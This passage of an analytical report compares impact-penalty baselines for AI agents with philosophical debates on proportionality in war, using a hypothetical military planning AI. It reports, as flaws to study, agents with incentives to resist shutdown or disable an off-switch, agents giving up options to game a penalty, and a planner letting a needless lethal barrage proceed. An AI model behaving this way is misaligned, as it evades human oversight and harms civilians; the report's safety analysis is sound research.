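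Naiff and Goel warn that undoing an old change can do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on it. In a town relieved a month ago, families have returned, the hospital has sent away its reserve of food, and some residents have told the relieving army who helped the enemy. Handing the town back to the enemy now could be worse for the residents than never relieving it.

Some offsetting is desirable, though. Lindner and colleagues take an example from later work by Krakovna and others, in which an agent sent out shopping has to open the front door. The agent should close the door after leaving, because otherwise the wind may knock over a vase. They distinguish effects that were a means to the task, which the agent should undo, from effects that were the point of the task, which it should leave alone. An army that lays mines beside the road to protect its convoy should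 clear them afterwards, but it should not restore the siege. A garrison is harder to classify, because it was a means of opening the road and may now be the only thing keeping it open.

Krakovna and others propose rewarding the agent for every state in which the task remains done, so the planner would earn points for each day the road stays open. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to stop the planner from abandoning the town may also outweigh the harm it does in holding the town, for instance by demolishing the houses that overlook the road. Some tasks, such as escorting convoys through a winter, have no finished state to reward. And a planner that earns points every day has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that offsetting is still unsolved and that the field needs a new baseline.

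Naiff and Goel are less worried about this baseline over short periods. They suggest that an agent could choose a course of action for a fixed period and compare it with inaction over that period only. A planner working in 30-day blocks would then have no reason to undo relief it had brought to a town in an earlier block. It could still give up a town it had relieved in the same block, and it would ignore harm that appeared only after the block ended.

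### When the likely alternative is worse

Kavka's proposal appeals to engineers because it makes the baseline a question of fact. An analyst can try to forecast what the state would most likely do instead, without first settling what it ought to do. The human-staff baseline has the same appeal.

McMahan considers one objection to Kavka's test decisive, and traces it to an article he wrote with Robert McKim in 1993. Suppose a state is considering a humanitarian intervention and would most likely commit genocide if it did not intervene. The intervention would save 1,000 people and kill 200,000, while the genocide would kill 500,000. Compared with what the state would otherwise do, the intervention saves 301,000 lives. Kavka's test therefore counts it as proportionate, along with any other intervention that does less harm than the genocide, even though the state could do neither.

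The comparison may be sound as advice to an outsider. If an adviser can influence only whether the state intervenes, and the genocide will follow if it doesn't, I think the adviser should hope for the intervention. But that doesn't make the intervention proportionate, because the harm that makes it look good is harm the same state is choosing to do.

A planner can be in the adviser's position. If the human staff would have levelled the suburb and killed 1,000 people, a planner that finds a way to kill 900 has reduced the harm, and its designers may be glad of it. But the penalty would be zero, which a commander could misread as a sign that the plan is clean. Using what the staff would have done as the baseline would also let a brutal army's planner kill more civilians without penalty than a careful army's planner facing the same town, because the brutal army's staff would have done worse.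 Mellow and Hurka respond by allowing only morally acceptable alternatives in the baseline.

### War and containment in Iraq

The economists Davis, Murphy and Topel (2006) made a comparison of Kavka's kind for the 2003 invasion of Iraq in *War in Iraq versus Containment*. They revised an essay they had circulated shortly before the invasion, and relied mainly on what people knew or could have known in early 2003. They compared the war with containment, the policy it replaced, which consisted of economic sanctions, weapons inspections, no-fly zones and naval patrols. Containment was the leading alternative to war, and it was far from doing nothing, since it occupied about 28,000 U.S. troops, 30 ships and 200 aircraft.

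They estimated the annual cost of those forces in two ways, got $11.3 billion and $17.8 billion, and used the average, $14.5 billion. They then assumed a 3 percent chance each year that the dangerous regime would give way peacefully to a harmless one, and discounted future costs at 2 percent a year, which gives a total of $297 billion. They also priced the risks that containment would require costly threats, a limited war, or a later full-scale war, or would leave the United States more exposed to a terrorist attack.

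| Policy | Cost to the United States (2003 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Containment, if it always worked | $297 billion |
| Containment, with the added risks | $346 billion to $705 billion |
| War, range of pre-invasion expectations | $106 billion to $872 billion |
| War, as it looked in January 2006 | $410 billion to $630 billion |

The cheapest war in this range has two months of major combat and a small occupation that ends by December 2005. In the most expensive, a dangerous new regime emerges after a long occupation and the United States goes back to containment. The ranges overlap too much to show which policy was cheaper. The cost of containment depends heavily on the 3 percent figure, which was supported with historical cases such as the long survival of the Soviet Union and North Korea. Containment costs $212 billion at 5 percent and $371 billion at 2 percent.

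Their forecast for Iraqi lives was less evenly balanced, and they concluded that containment would probably kill more Iraqis than war. They judged that the regime and its policies had been causing between 10,000 and 30,000 premature deaths a year under containment, and assumed this would continue as long as the regime lasted. With the same 3 percent chance of peaceful change and the same discount rate, the total is 200,000 to 600,000 deaths. For the war, they drew on the 1991 Gulf War, which had killed up to 35,000 Iraqis, and on Michael O'Hanlon's forecast of 2,000 to 50,000 military deaths, with civilian deaths in a similar range. They also expected the war to raise Iraqis' economic welfare by about half, assuming that over 20 years the country would recover all the income per head it had lost under Saddam Hussein.

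The deaths counted under containment include many children who died under the sanctions. Davis and colleagues cite an estimate by the public health researcher Richard Garfield of at least 106,000 excess deaths among children under five between August 1991 and March 1998, about a quarter of them mainly associated with the Gulf War. Davis and colleagues hold the Iraqi regime responsible, because it defied the Security Council and spent oil money on palaces. But the governments considering the invasion also supported the sanctions and could have pressed to change them. Davis and colleagues explicitly set aside whether a revised containment policy could have achieved its aims with less harm to Iraqis. The invading states were therefore helping to endanger some of the people the war appears to save, which makes this a real but milder case of McMahan and McKim's objection.

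In *The Economic Costs of the Iraq War*, Bilmes and Stiglitz (2006) put the war's true cost to the United States above $1 trillion even if all the troops were home by 2010, and perhaps above $2 trillion if some stayed until 2015. Their totals are higher partly because they include interest on the war debt and damage to the wider economy. Their budget figures without interest come to between $652 billion and $883 billion, which is still more than Davis and colleagues thought likely that January. Both estimates far exceeded the $50 billion to $60 billion that the administration had expected.

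Bilmes and Stiglitz mention estimates that more than 30,000 Iraqis, or even 100,000, had been killed by early 2006. At the rates Davis and colleagues assumed, three years of containment would have killed 30,000 to 90,000, so by then the war could have prevented up to 60,000 deaths or added up to 70,000. Davis and colleagues had named a long civil war as perhaps the strongest reason to doubt their forecast. Sectarian fighting did grow into a civil war in 2006, and Islamic State seized Mosul in 2014. But a higher death toll does not by itself prove the forecast wrong, because the baseline is so uncertain. If the war killed 200,000 people, for example, it killed as many as containment would have in 20 years at their lower rate, or in less than seven years at their higher one.

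## Resetting the baseline at every decision

The stepwise baseline resets at every decision, so the penalty compares acting now with doing nothing now. If the planner destroyed a bridge last week, the bridge is missing from both today's baseline and the actual world, so today's penalty covers only what today's orders change. Philosophers of war have a similar dispute about whether an army deciding to fight on should count the people it has already killed.

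### Charging each change once

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline because the inaction baseline penalizes a single effect repeatedly. Suppose headquarters scores the planner daily, a missing bridge counts as a deviation of 5, and the campaign has 60 days left. With the inaction baseline, the bridge still stands in the comparison world every day, so the planner loses 300 points. With the stepwise baseline, it loses 5 points when it orders the bridge destroyed and none afterwards. The planner loses no points for doing nothing, because the actual world and the baseline are then identical. A planner that has relieved a town therefore has no incentive to give it back.

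They compared the baselines in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. The version that passed all five tests combined the stepwise baseline with a penalty for changes in both directions and a nine-step look-ahead. When they changed only the baseline, the starting-state agent disabled the off-switch and stopped the pallet, and the inaction agent put the vase back. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline for the same reasons, though its penalty counts only harmful changes. But none of the five tests required the agent to stop something it had set in motion, and the most serious objection to the stepwise baseline concerns such cases.

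### Simulating what follows

In its simplest form, the stepwise baseline misses any harm that takes longer than one step to appear. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. One step later, the vase is still whole. By the time it hits the ground, the baseline also includes a broken vase, because doing nothing while it fell would not have saved it.

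The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what would happen if the agent did nothing from a given moment on. The agent runs one simulation that begins after its action and another that begins after a step of inaction, and the penalty depends on the difference:

penalty = λ × d(future if the planner acts now and then stops, future if the planner stops now)

The vase breaks in the first simulation and survives in the second, so the agent loses points as soon as it lets go.

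The simulations must run far enough ahead to include the harm. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later step, which leaves out everything after it. Krakovna and colleagues average over all later steps and give distant ones less weight. With a discount of 0.9 per day, a permanent loss that begins 30 days after the action counts about 4 percent as much as one that begins at once (0.9 to the power of 30). If a planner cuts the power to a pumping station and people start dying of cholera a month later, their deaths add very little to the penalty. A discount of 0.99 raises the weight to 74 percent, but then the planner's forecasts of what the enemy and the relief agencies will do have to stay accurate for months.

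Each rollout also assumes that the planner stops, and stopping in the middle of an operation can be disastrous. Lindner and colleagues consider this a particular problem for the stepwise baseline, because every comparison starts from the agent's current state.

Suppose the planner sends a battalion across a river on Monday and intends to send ammunition on Tuesday. In Monday's rollout the ammunition never comes, so the enemy destroys the battalion and shells the villages on the bank. The planner loses points for a disaster it intends to prevent. By Tuesday the disaster is part of the baseline. Depending on the deviation measure, the planner may then lose points again for preventing it, or may do smaller harm to the villages without penalty.

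### When the planner's own danger becomes the default

Even with perfect forecasts, the stepwise baseline gives an agent no reason to remove a danger it has created. Krakovna and colleagues show this with the agent that opens the front door to go shopping. When it opens the door, the wind knocks over a vase in the rollout, and the agent loses points for the vase whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty.

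In Krakovna's red-light example, an agent has to drive along a straight road where a pedestrian is crossing at a red light further on. Once the agent has accelerated, the car keeps its speed unless the agent intervenes. When the agent accelerates, the rollout includes the pedestrian's death, and the agent loses points for it. A moment later the death is part of the default outcome, so the agent loses no more points for driving on. It may even lose points for braking, because braking changes the default. With the inaction baseline, the car would still be parked and the pedestrian alive, so the agent has a reason to brake.

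Armies often create defaults of this kind. Suppose the planner schedules a dawn barrage on a crossroads, and the guns will fire unless someone cancels the order. The planner expects the barrage to kill 30 civilians and accepts a penalty of 30 points to open the road. During the night the enemy withdraws, so the barrage no longer serves any purpose. Letting it go ahead adds no penalty, because the 30 deaths are already in the baseline. Cancelling it would save 30 people, but the planner gets no credit for this if the measure ignores improvements, and is penalized another 30 points if the measure counts changes in both directions.

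The result is worse if refugees fill the crossroads after the planner has given the order. The original forecast doesn't include them, and by the next decision their deaths are part of the default, so the penalty never counts them.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend measuring from the start of the task, which catches delayed harm more reliably but brings back the incentive to undo the task's results. A designer could instead keep the stepwise baseline and return the 30 points if the planner cancels the barrage. This works only if the measure distinguishes harm from benefit, because otherwise the planner could also regain points by handing back the town.

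### Giving up options to lower the penalty

The stepwise baseline can also make an agent inconsistent over time, meaning that it gains by restricting its own later choices. Suppose a robot using attainable utility preservation earns 20 points for reaching a blue button, and its one auxiliary goal is to reach a red button worth 10 points. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9.

1. The robot starts seven steps from the red button, so its ability to pursue the auxiliary goal is worth 10 × 0.9⁷, or 4.8 points.
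2. The direct route to the blue button takes eight steps, which makes the reward worth 8.6 points. It passes within three steps of the red button. The robot's ability to reach the red button rises to 7.3 points on the way and falls back to 4.8.
3. The penalty counts both changes, about 5 points in all, so the direct route scores 3.6.
4. Now suppose the robot can first, at no cost in time, block itself from moving south for 31 turns. The red button lies to the south, so the value of being able to reach it drops at once from 4.8 points to 0.3, for a penalty of 4.5.
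5. The robot then takes the same route with no further penalty and scores 4.1.

The robot never intended to press the red button, so it has accepted a loss to remove an option it would not have used. It has no opponent to influence by doing this, unlike a garrison that burns its boats to convince the enemy that it will fight. A planner whose auxiliary goals include controlling a reservoir might do something similar by sending its engineers away before its column passes the dam. If the enemy then damages the dam, nobody will be there to repair it.

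The same trick works with the starting-state and inaction baselines, so it gives a designer little reason to prefer either. The trick also depends on penalizing changes in ability, so a penalty that counted only civilian deaths would not reward the planner for sending the engineers away.

### Whether past deaths count

Ten days before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Jimmy Carter wrote that a war's violence "must be proportional to the injury we have suffered". McMahan (2015), in *Proportionality and Time*, considers this a misunderstanding because defence aims to prevent future harm, so past attacks matter only as evidence of what the enemy will do next. He then asks whether a side should count the harm it has already done when deciding whether to continue. Neither McMahan nor Turner and colleagues compare this question with the choice of a baseline for an AI system. The comparison is this report's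 interpretation, and it holds only in part.

McMahan's Test Case is a war whose aim is important enough to justify killing 1,000 innocent civilians as a side effect, and no more. At first, all the evidence suggests that the army can stay within that limit. It kills 1,000 civilians and achieves nothing. New, reliable evidence then shows that it can still succeed, but would kill another 500 in doing so. (The same numbers apply to its own soldiers.) On the Quota View, the first judgement set a limit for the whole war, so the army must stop, even if succeeding would kill only one more civilian. On the Prospective View, only future harm counts, and 500 deaths are well within what the aim can justify.

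McMahan was drawn to the Quota View but came to reject it, largely because of arguments by Victor Tadros. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a branch track, where it will kill one. By assumption, killing two people to save the five would be proportionate and killing three would not. When the bystander pulls the switch, it malfunctions and kills two people nearby, and the trolley keeps heading toward the five. She repairs the switch in time to use it again. If she uses it, she'll have killed three people in all, but McMahan thinks she may do so, because her choice is still between one death and five.

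The argument is stronger when someone else makes the second attempt. If a different bystander repairs the switch, the two earlier deaths don't seem to count against her. Similarly, the first army in the Test Case might withdraw, and another state might then fight its own war for the same cause and win, killing 500 civilians. McMahan finds it implausible that the second state may do this while the first may not, given that the same people would die for the same result. The first state's war is disproportionate whatever it does now, since it has already killed 1,000 people without achieving its aim. It can either stop or achieve the aim through further deaths that the aim still justifies.

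The Prospective View and the stepwise baseline both exclude people who are already dead, but they differ over people whom earlier orders will kill. McMahan would count the 30 civilians at the crossroads because they are still alive and the army can spare them. The stepwise baseline leaves them out, so his argument doesn't excuse the planner that lets the barrage go ahead.

None of the baselines reproduces the Quota View, because under a simple penalty per death, past deaths never affect the choice between plans. A designer who wanted a quota would have to add it separately.

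### Restarting the allowance

The Prospective View seems to let an army reset its limit on civilian deaths indefinitely. Suppose the limit is 1,000, and after killing 800 civilians the army learns that it can't win within that limit but can win by killing fewer than 1,000 more. It may continue with a new limit of 1,000, and if that forecast also proves wrong, it may reset the limit again.

McMahan replies that a long run of reasonable but mistaken forecasts is extremely unlikely. A government that keeps making mistaken forecasts is almost certainly incompetent or biased, so each failure should make its next forecast less credible, and continuing the war would soon be disproportionate. To see how soon, suppose the army in the Test Case keeps predicting that 500 more deaths will be enough, and headquarters multiplies each prediction by the factor by which the first estimate now looks too low.

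| Civilians killed so far | New forecast | Correction | Corrected forecast | Continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | × 1.5 | 750 | Yes |
| 1,500 | 500 | × 2 | 1,000 | Just within the limit |
| 2,000 | 500 | × 2.5 | 1,250 | No |

The war does stop under this crude rule, but only after twice as many deaths as anyone thought the aim could justify. A stepwise penalty doesn't include such a correction, so headquarters would have to record the planner's past forecasts and use them to adjust the next one.

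McMahan also thinks the Prospective View is right in principle, no matter how many attempts have failed. If a government can save a life for a penny with a 99.99 percent chance of success, it should spend the next penny even after 10 billion failures. This is convincing because the next attempt costs almost nothing, but it is less convincing when every attempt may kill someone.

Moellendorf (2015), in *Ending Wars*, defends a fixed budget, arguing that proportionality assumes a just cause has limited value and that ignoring past deaths allows an army to kill without limit for that cause. Moellendorf adds that the Prospective View implies that people who criticized the war in Afghanistan for its cumulative harm misunderstood proportionality. In response to the trolley argument, Moellendorf gives a version in which the bystander may kill up to three people to save five, the faulty switch kills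 three without saving the five, and a second attempt would kill a fourth. Counting all the deaths, the bystander must choose between killing three while the five die and killing four to save the five. By assumption, four is too many, so the case doesn't force anyone to ignore the first three.

That blocks the inference, but the second attempt still leaves four more people alive. Moellendorf's description also fits badly when a second bystander pulls the switch, since she has killed nobody. If the budget belongs to the cause, she has none left. If it belongs to whoever does the killing, an army can get a new budget by handing the war to an ally, and a headquarters can get one by installing a new version of its planner.

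McMahan calls David Rodin's position intermediate, while Lazar (2018), in *Moral Sunk Costs*, counts Rodin among those who look only forward. In *Ending War*, Rodin (2011) considers a war that would be proportionate at up to 1,000 deaths. After 500 deaths and little progress, it is now expected to take another 700. Rodin thinks that ignoring the first 500 would give an almost limitless licence to escalate, especially since professional soldiers tend to believe that one more push will succeed. One remedy would be to demand much stronger evidence for the revised estimate than for the first. The other is to accept that it can be right to continue a war one knows to be unjust as a whole. Rodin compares this to a squatter who accidentally sets fire to the house and must stay to put the fire out, despite having no right to be there.

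The first remedy is easier for a planner to use because the second doesn't specify how much more killing would be acceptable. Under the first, someone other than the planner could check any forecast that would take the campaign past its original estimate.

Lazar suggests a middle way, the Discount View, on which past deaths weaken the case for continuing but never remove it. We have reason to rescue people partly because their lives are good, which failed attempts don't change, and partly because of what we owe them as individuals. Lazar argues that this second reason weakens as others die for their sake, because the people in danger have already had a fair chance of rescue. A small risk to others can therefore still be justified after many failures, but a large one eventually can't.

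Uzan (2020), in *Moral Sunk Costs in War and Self-Defence*, puts all these views into one formula:

remaining allowance = original allowance − deaths so far × weight of a past death

For the Test Case it gives these results, with the weights in the Discount and Addition rows chosen only as examples:

| View | Weight of a past death | Remaining allowance | May the army kill 500 more? |
|---|---|---|---|
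| Quota | 100% | 0 | No |
| Discount | 80% | 200 | No |
| Discount | 40% | 600 | Yes |
| Prospective | 0% | 1,000 | Yes |
| Addition | −20% | 1,200 | Yes |

The Discount View cannot settle the case without a specific weight, and Lazar deliberately does not give one. The negative weight in the last row represents the idea that past deaths are a reason to fight on. McMahan defends a limited version of this idea, the Redemption Thesis, which holds that achieving a just cause partly redeems the deaths of the soldiers who died for it. But he gives this little or no weight as a justification for killing innocent people, so it would not raise the civilian allowance in the Test Case.

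### The legal test for a single attack

The law of armed conflict also applies its proportionality test to each attack separately. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A commander considering an attack tonight weighs the harm expected from that attack against its expected advantage, without counting the civilians killed in an attack last month.

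The Protocol does cover the dawn barrage. Article 57(2)(b) requires an army to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive. An officer who learns at midnight that refugees have filled the crossroads must reconsider a barrage approved the evening before. A planner with a stepwise penalty would need this rule added as a separate instruction.

Testing each attack separately can miss the total harm of a campaign. Suppose the planner takes a suburb house by house in 100 attacks. Each attack is likely to kill two civilians, and each house is valuable enough to the army to pass the test. The attacks kill 200 people, but nobody has had to decide whether the suburb was worth 200 lives. The planner may also count one advantage many times, for example by justifying each of ten strikes as helping to open the same road.

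Harm can also build up without showing in any single attack. Suppose a hospital can run on any one of three substations, and the planner destroys two of them in separate strikes. The hospital still has power after each strike, so neither seems to do patients much harm when judged separately. But the hospital then depends on one substation, and an ordinary breakdown there could kill people. A good enough rollout would attribute some of that risk to the second strike. It would attribute less to the first, because an inaction rollout assumes that the planner gives no further orders and so leaves out the second strike.

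Just war theory also tests the war as a whole. *The Just War Framework* rejects the idea that this test and the test for single acts rest on different principles, and suggests that one set of principles governs all harm to people who have not consented to it. Either way, someone has to consider the total harm, which a planner that scores each attack separately won't do.

Some states, including the United Kingdom, tried to widen the legal comparison by declaring, when they ratified the Protocol, that the relevant advantage is that expected from the attack as a whole and not only from isolated parts of it. But no rule fixes how large an attack can be, and a planner that drafts the orders also decides where one attack ends and the next begins. It could plan the strikes on the two substations as separate attacks, so that neither seems to endanger the hospital. It could also treat the 100 assaults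 on the suburb as one attack, so that the value of the whole suburb counts in favour of each assault.

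## A permissible alternative as the baseline

If a state judges its war against what it would otherwise have done, then the worse its other intentions are, the better the war looks. Mellow and Hurka respond by comparing a war only with something the state could permissibly do instead.

*Counterfactuals and the Proportionality Criterion* argues that the baseline "must contain a moral qualifier". In McMahan and McKim's example, the qualifier removes the genocide from the comparison. If the state could permissibly stay at home, its intervention saves 1,000 people and kills 200,000, which results in 199,000 more deaths than the baseline. Under Kavka's test, the same intervention appeared to save lives.

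In a 2005 article, Hurka still used doing nothing as the baseline. He thanked Mellow, his doctoral student at Calgary, in that article. In the later *Proportionality and Necessity*, he restricts the baseline in two ways and cites Mellow's article on the issue.

### Hurka's two restrictions

The first restriction excludes wrongful alternatives. Hurka imagines a nation considering an immensely destructive war over a trivial cause. If it doesn't fight this war, it will fight an even more destructive one with no just cause. The prospect of the second war can't make the first one proportionate, so he leaves the second war out of the comparison.

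That may still leave many alternatives, so the second restriction picks the least beneficial one that is morally permitted. Suppose two nations are considering the same war, with the same cause and the same destruction. The first would otherwise spend the money on welfare programmes that greatly help its poor. The second would spend it on tax breaks for the rich, which are permissible but do much less good. If the war scores 500 on a single scale, the welfare programmes 900 and the tax breaks 100, the war is 400 points worse than the alternative for the first nation and 400 points better for the second. Hurka asks why a nation's good works at home should make it less free to fight, so he uses the same baseline for both wars. If the tax breaks are the least beneficial permissible alternative, the war is 400 points better than the baseline for both nations.

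This standard is lenient because a war compares better with the least beneficial permitted alternative than with any other permitted one. Duties make it stricter. If a state has a duty to do something, every permitted alternative includes doing it, so the loss counts against a war that prevents it. Mellow accepts that if a war keeps a state from meeting a duty to relieve poverty, the harm of the unrelieved poverty belongs in the calculation. But he also reports a common view that elected leaders have wide discretion over public money and no such duty.

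Suppose the planner wants to divert trucks that carry drinking water to a district the army controls. If the army is obliged to supply the district with water, every permitted alternative includes the deliveries, and any deaths from thirst count against the plan. If the deliveries are voluntary, a permitted alternative could leave them out, and the deaths may not count.

McMahan would not treat such cases as questions of proportionality. He describes a state that can afford either a humanitarian war that would save 10,000 people or the eradication of a disease that would kill 100,000, but not both. He thinks the war might be proportionate and necessary but still wrong, because the state should have spent the money on eradicating the disease. A designer could follow him by reserving the water trucks under a separate rule, so that the planner could never take them. A penalty lets the planner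 take them whenever the military gain is large enough.

### How far McMahan's objections succeed

McMahan considers three ways to choose among permissible alternatives and rejects all of them. The table shows how much the three methods differ in the case of the besieged town. It gives the deaths above the baseline for each of the planner's three plans over 30 days, assuming the commander may permissibly hold the line and leave the town under siege.

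| Permitted alternative used as the baseline | Deaths in the baseline | Suburb assault (130 deaths) | Longer route (170 deaths) | Artillery (1,040 deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely: the staff's seven-day plan | 300 | 0 | 0 | 740 |
| Best: the suburb assault | 130 | 0 | 40 | 910 |
| Least beneficial: hold the line | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

McMahan calls the most likely permitted alternative arbitrary, because it makes proportionality depend on what the state happens to be inclined to do. Hurka's two nations raise the same problem. If a careful staff would kill 20 civilians while opening the road and a rougher but still law-abiding staff would kill 60, their baselines are 300 and 340 deaths. A plan that leads to 340 deaths then exceeds the careful staff's baseline by 40 but not the rougher staff's. The objection is sound, but the arbitrariness is limited because neither staff can use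 an atrocity as its baseline. This baseline also has a practical advantage, because a designer can look up what a staff has done in earlier operations.

Using the best permitted alternative as the baseline would, in McMahan's words, "convert proportionality into a maximizing requirement". This doesn't matter if the planner only ranks plans, since it already selects the one with the highest score. But it is a problem if a commander approves only plans with no penalty. The commander would then reject the longer route, which has a penalty of 40 deaths, even though the planner's side would kill only 10 civilians on it, compared with 50 in the suburb. Many people would think the longer route permissible, and some would prefer it.

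McMahan objects to Hurka's choice by imagining a state whose worst permissible alternative to war is collecting debts from poor countries. If the state goes to war, it won't collect the debts. Measured against debt collection, the poor countries' relief counts as a benefit of the war and could help offset the killing of bystanders. For instance, if collecting the debts would have led to 300 deaths, a war that kills 1,000 bystanders would appear to cause a net loss of only 700 lives.

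Hurka can answer this with another part of his theory, on which economic benefits may count when they follow from achieving the just cause, but not when they follow only from the means. If Saddam Hussein had also conquered Saudi Arabia in 1990 and driven up the price of oil, preventing the damage to the world economy would have counted in favour of the war, because it would have followed from ending the occupation. The debtors' relief follows only from the state being busy with the fighting, so it should not count. Mellow also argues that the relevant goods and harms are less open-ended than people sometimes presume. McMahan's objection therefore defeats Hurka's baseline taken alone, but probably not the baseline combined with Hurka's limits on benefits.

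A planner has no such limits unless someone builds them in. If its penalty compares total deaths, the 300 lives offset 300 of the bystanders' deaths. A measure that compares losses person by person and ignores gains would avoid this, but the last row of the table would still be a problem. If leaving the town under siege is permissible, Hurka's baseline gives the artillery plan no penalty. But if the commander has a duty to relieve the town, and the staff's seven-day plan is the worst permissible way to do so, the same artillery plan gets a penalty of 740. Forecasts can't settle which penalty is right, because that depends on what the army owes the town.

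This baseline can also be circular, a problem McMahan's three objections don't cover. A plan is permissible only if it is proportionate, and judging whether it is proportionate requires a baseline. Hurka's example of the two wars avoids the problem, because the second war has no just cause and is wrong however many people it kills. Levelling the suburb to destroy the soldiers in it is harder to exclude, because the objection to it is that it kills too many people. One way to avoid the circularity is to start from a single plan that almost everyone would accept as permissible and judge the others against it.

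In a later chapter in *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, McMahan still finds the objections to all these formulas apparently decisive, and he has become less confident that any formula could work. He credits Ben Bronner with showing that different counterfactuals matter in different cases, partly because two causes can each be enough to produce the same harm. For example, if two enemy batteries are each about to destroy a bridge, the bridge survives only if both are silenced. If Bronner is right, a designer should not expect one definition of the baseline to suit every operation, and may do better to have people write a default for each.

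### A default that people write

In the AI literature, Lindner and colleagues already define the baseline as the state that results from following a "default" or "safe" policy, starting either from the beginning or from the current state. Doing nothing is the simplest such policy. For the besieged town, officers could instead write a default under which the army holds its positions, returns fire only at guns that are shelling the town, and supplies every unit already in the field.

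Such a default would help with the battalion that crosses the river on Monday and needs ammunition on Tuesday. If the simulation follows the written default after Monday's crossing, the ammunition arrives and the planner isn't penalized for a disaster it never intended. Lindner and colleagues similarly suggest simulating the current policy of an agent that jumps. If the simulation assumes that the agent does nothing after take-off, the agent can't plan its landing. A default written by people has the advantage that officers can read it and object to it before anyone uses it.

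A military default is hard to write because it has to cover every situation in which the planner might make a decision. The fallback for a car ends with the car parked at the roadside, but the enemy can attack an army wherever it stops. Even if the right default depended on only 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the bridge still stands or whether refugees are on the road, there would be more than a million combinations (2²⁰). Officers would have to write general rules and hope that they work in cases nobody has considered. Lindner and colleagues recommend testing a baseline in a series of settings increasingly close to real use. They compare this with running a trading program on past market data and then on deliberately extreme inputs. An army could test its default on past campaigns and in exercises, though neither would include everything a new enemy might do.

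Another possible baseline is the performance to expect from an agent that hands every decision to a human. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) discusses this proposal, which Vanessa Kosoy made in a 2021 blog post for an agent that can delegate any decision. Nobody has to write a million rules, since the human looks at the actual situation. But a busy headquarters can't answer every question a planner settles in seconds, so the designers would have to predict most of the human's answers. The human might also choose to level the suburb, so this baseline needs the same moral qualifier as Kavka's.

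Marklund and colleagues themselves use a simpler reference, the "baseline value", which is the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. Anything below it counts as detrimental. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below it too, so they add a second reference to mark how bad a result is. This "orthogonal value" is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want, such as a world whose contents are rearranged at random. A result counts as catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if:

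value of the result ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

In their worked example, a 48-by-48 grid, the orthogonal value is 0 and the baseline value is about 7.8. About 4.1 of that comes from the good state people have already put the world in, and about 3.7 from the improvements they are still making. A result of 3.9 would therefore be catastrophic to degree 0.5.

They acknowledge that the baseline value could fall below the orthogonal value if the starting state were bad and people kept making it worse, but call such examples contrived. A siege has both features to some extent. A shelled town is still worth far more to its residents than a random heap of its bricks, so the baseline value probably stays above the orthogonal value, but it can fall a long way. If the shelling turned the expected improvement of 3.7 into a loss of 2.1, the baseline value would fall from 7.8 to 2.0.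 A plan that left the town at 3.0 would then count as beneficial, even if the staff had a permissible plan that would have left it at 6.0.

A designer could instead use the staff's plan as the reference. Marklund and colleagues describe work by Cassidy Laidlaw and others that lets the designer choose any reference policy. Marklund's group objects that a result worse than a good reference policy need not be harmful. This objection is fair if the policy is used to define catastrophe. But an army deciding between the planner's plan and its staff's needs a comparison with a good human plan.

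### Fixing the default before anyone knows the cost

Whoever chooses the default after seeing a plan's death toll can make the plan look better. If the artillery plan kills 1,000 civilians, headquarters could say that it would otherwise have held the line, and the penalty of 740 would fall to zero.

Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, deals with this problem in a proposal for insuring AI agents. Before an agent takes any action with outside consequences, software charges it a toll:

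toll = risk of loss if the agent acts − risk of loss if it takes the safe default

The safe default is the action that keeps the same intent while committing the agent to as little as possible. Instead of sending an email, the agent saves a draft. Instead of paying an invoice, it prepares the payment for approval, and instead of deleting a database table, it records the proposed deletion. A contract fixes the default for each action in advance, and the operator can't change the default after seeing the toll. A negative toll counts as zero, so the agent earns no credit for it.

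Each agent starts with a budget of tolls. The software makes a cautious estimate of the next action's toll and allows the action only if the estimate fits within the remaining budget. Otherwise it blocks the action, substitutes the safe default or asks a human. As long as the estimates are high enough, the total toll can't exceed the budget. Chen does not claim that the agent's results will improve. For example, the agent may refuse to act if no less risky substitute exists.

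The military version of saving a draft would be to prepare a strike order and wait for an officer's approval. An unsent email usually harms nobody, but 40 people die in the besieged town each day the order waits. The toll also depends on what happens after the wait. Chen calls this the continuation policy and requires the contract to specify it too. Suppose the order waits for one day. If the staff then carry out their own seven-day plan, the default leads to 340 deaths, and the artillery plan's toll is 700. If the officer instead approves the artillery plan a day late, the default leads to 1,080 deaths, and the toll is zero because firing at once avoids a day of shelling. Waiting for approval is therefore a useful default only if the officer might reject the plan.

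Chen's scheme also partly deals with a planner that divides a campaign into many small attacks. The toll depends on the running total of harm within a defined unit, such as one legal entity over a set period. Suppose the total toll for a suburb is the number of civilian deaths squared, divided by 100. A single assault that kills 200 people incurs a toll of 400, and so do 100 assaults that kill two people each. The first of the small assaults adds only 0.04 to the toll, but the last adds almost 8. The scheme doesn't prevent a planner from moving an attack into a different unit. Chen leaves that to the people who draft the contract, who would have to combine units under common control and write rules against relabelling. They would also have to make sure that the running total captures the danger. A count of deaths would miss the attacks on the two substations, because nobody dies when either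 one is hit.

### Who writes the default for a war

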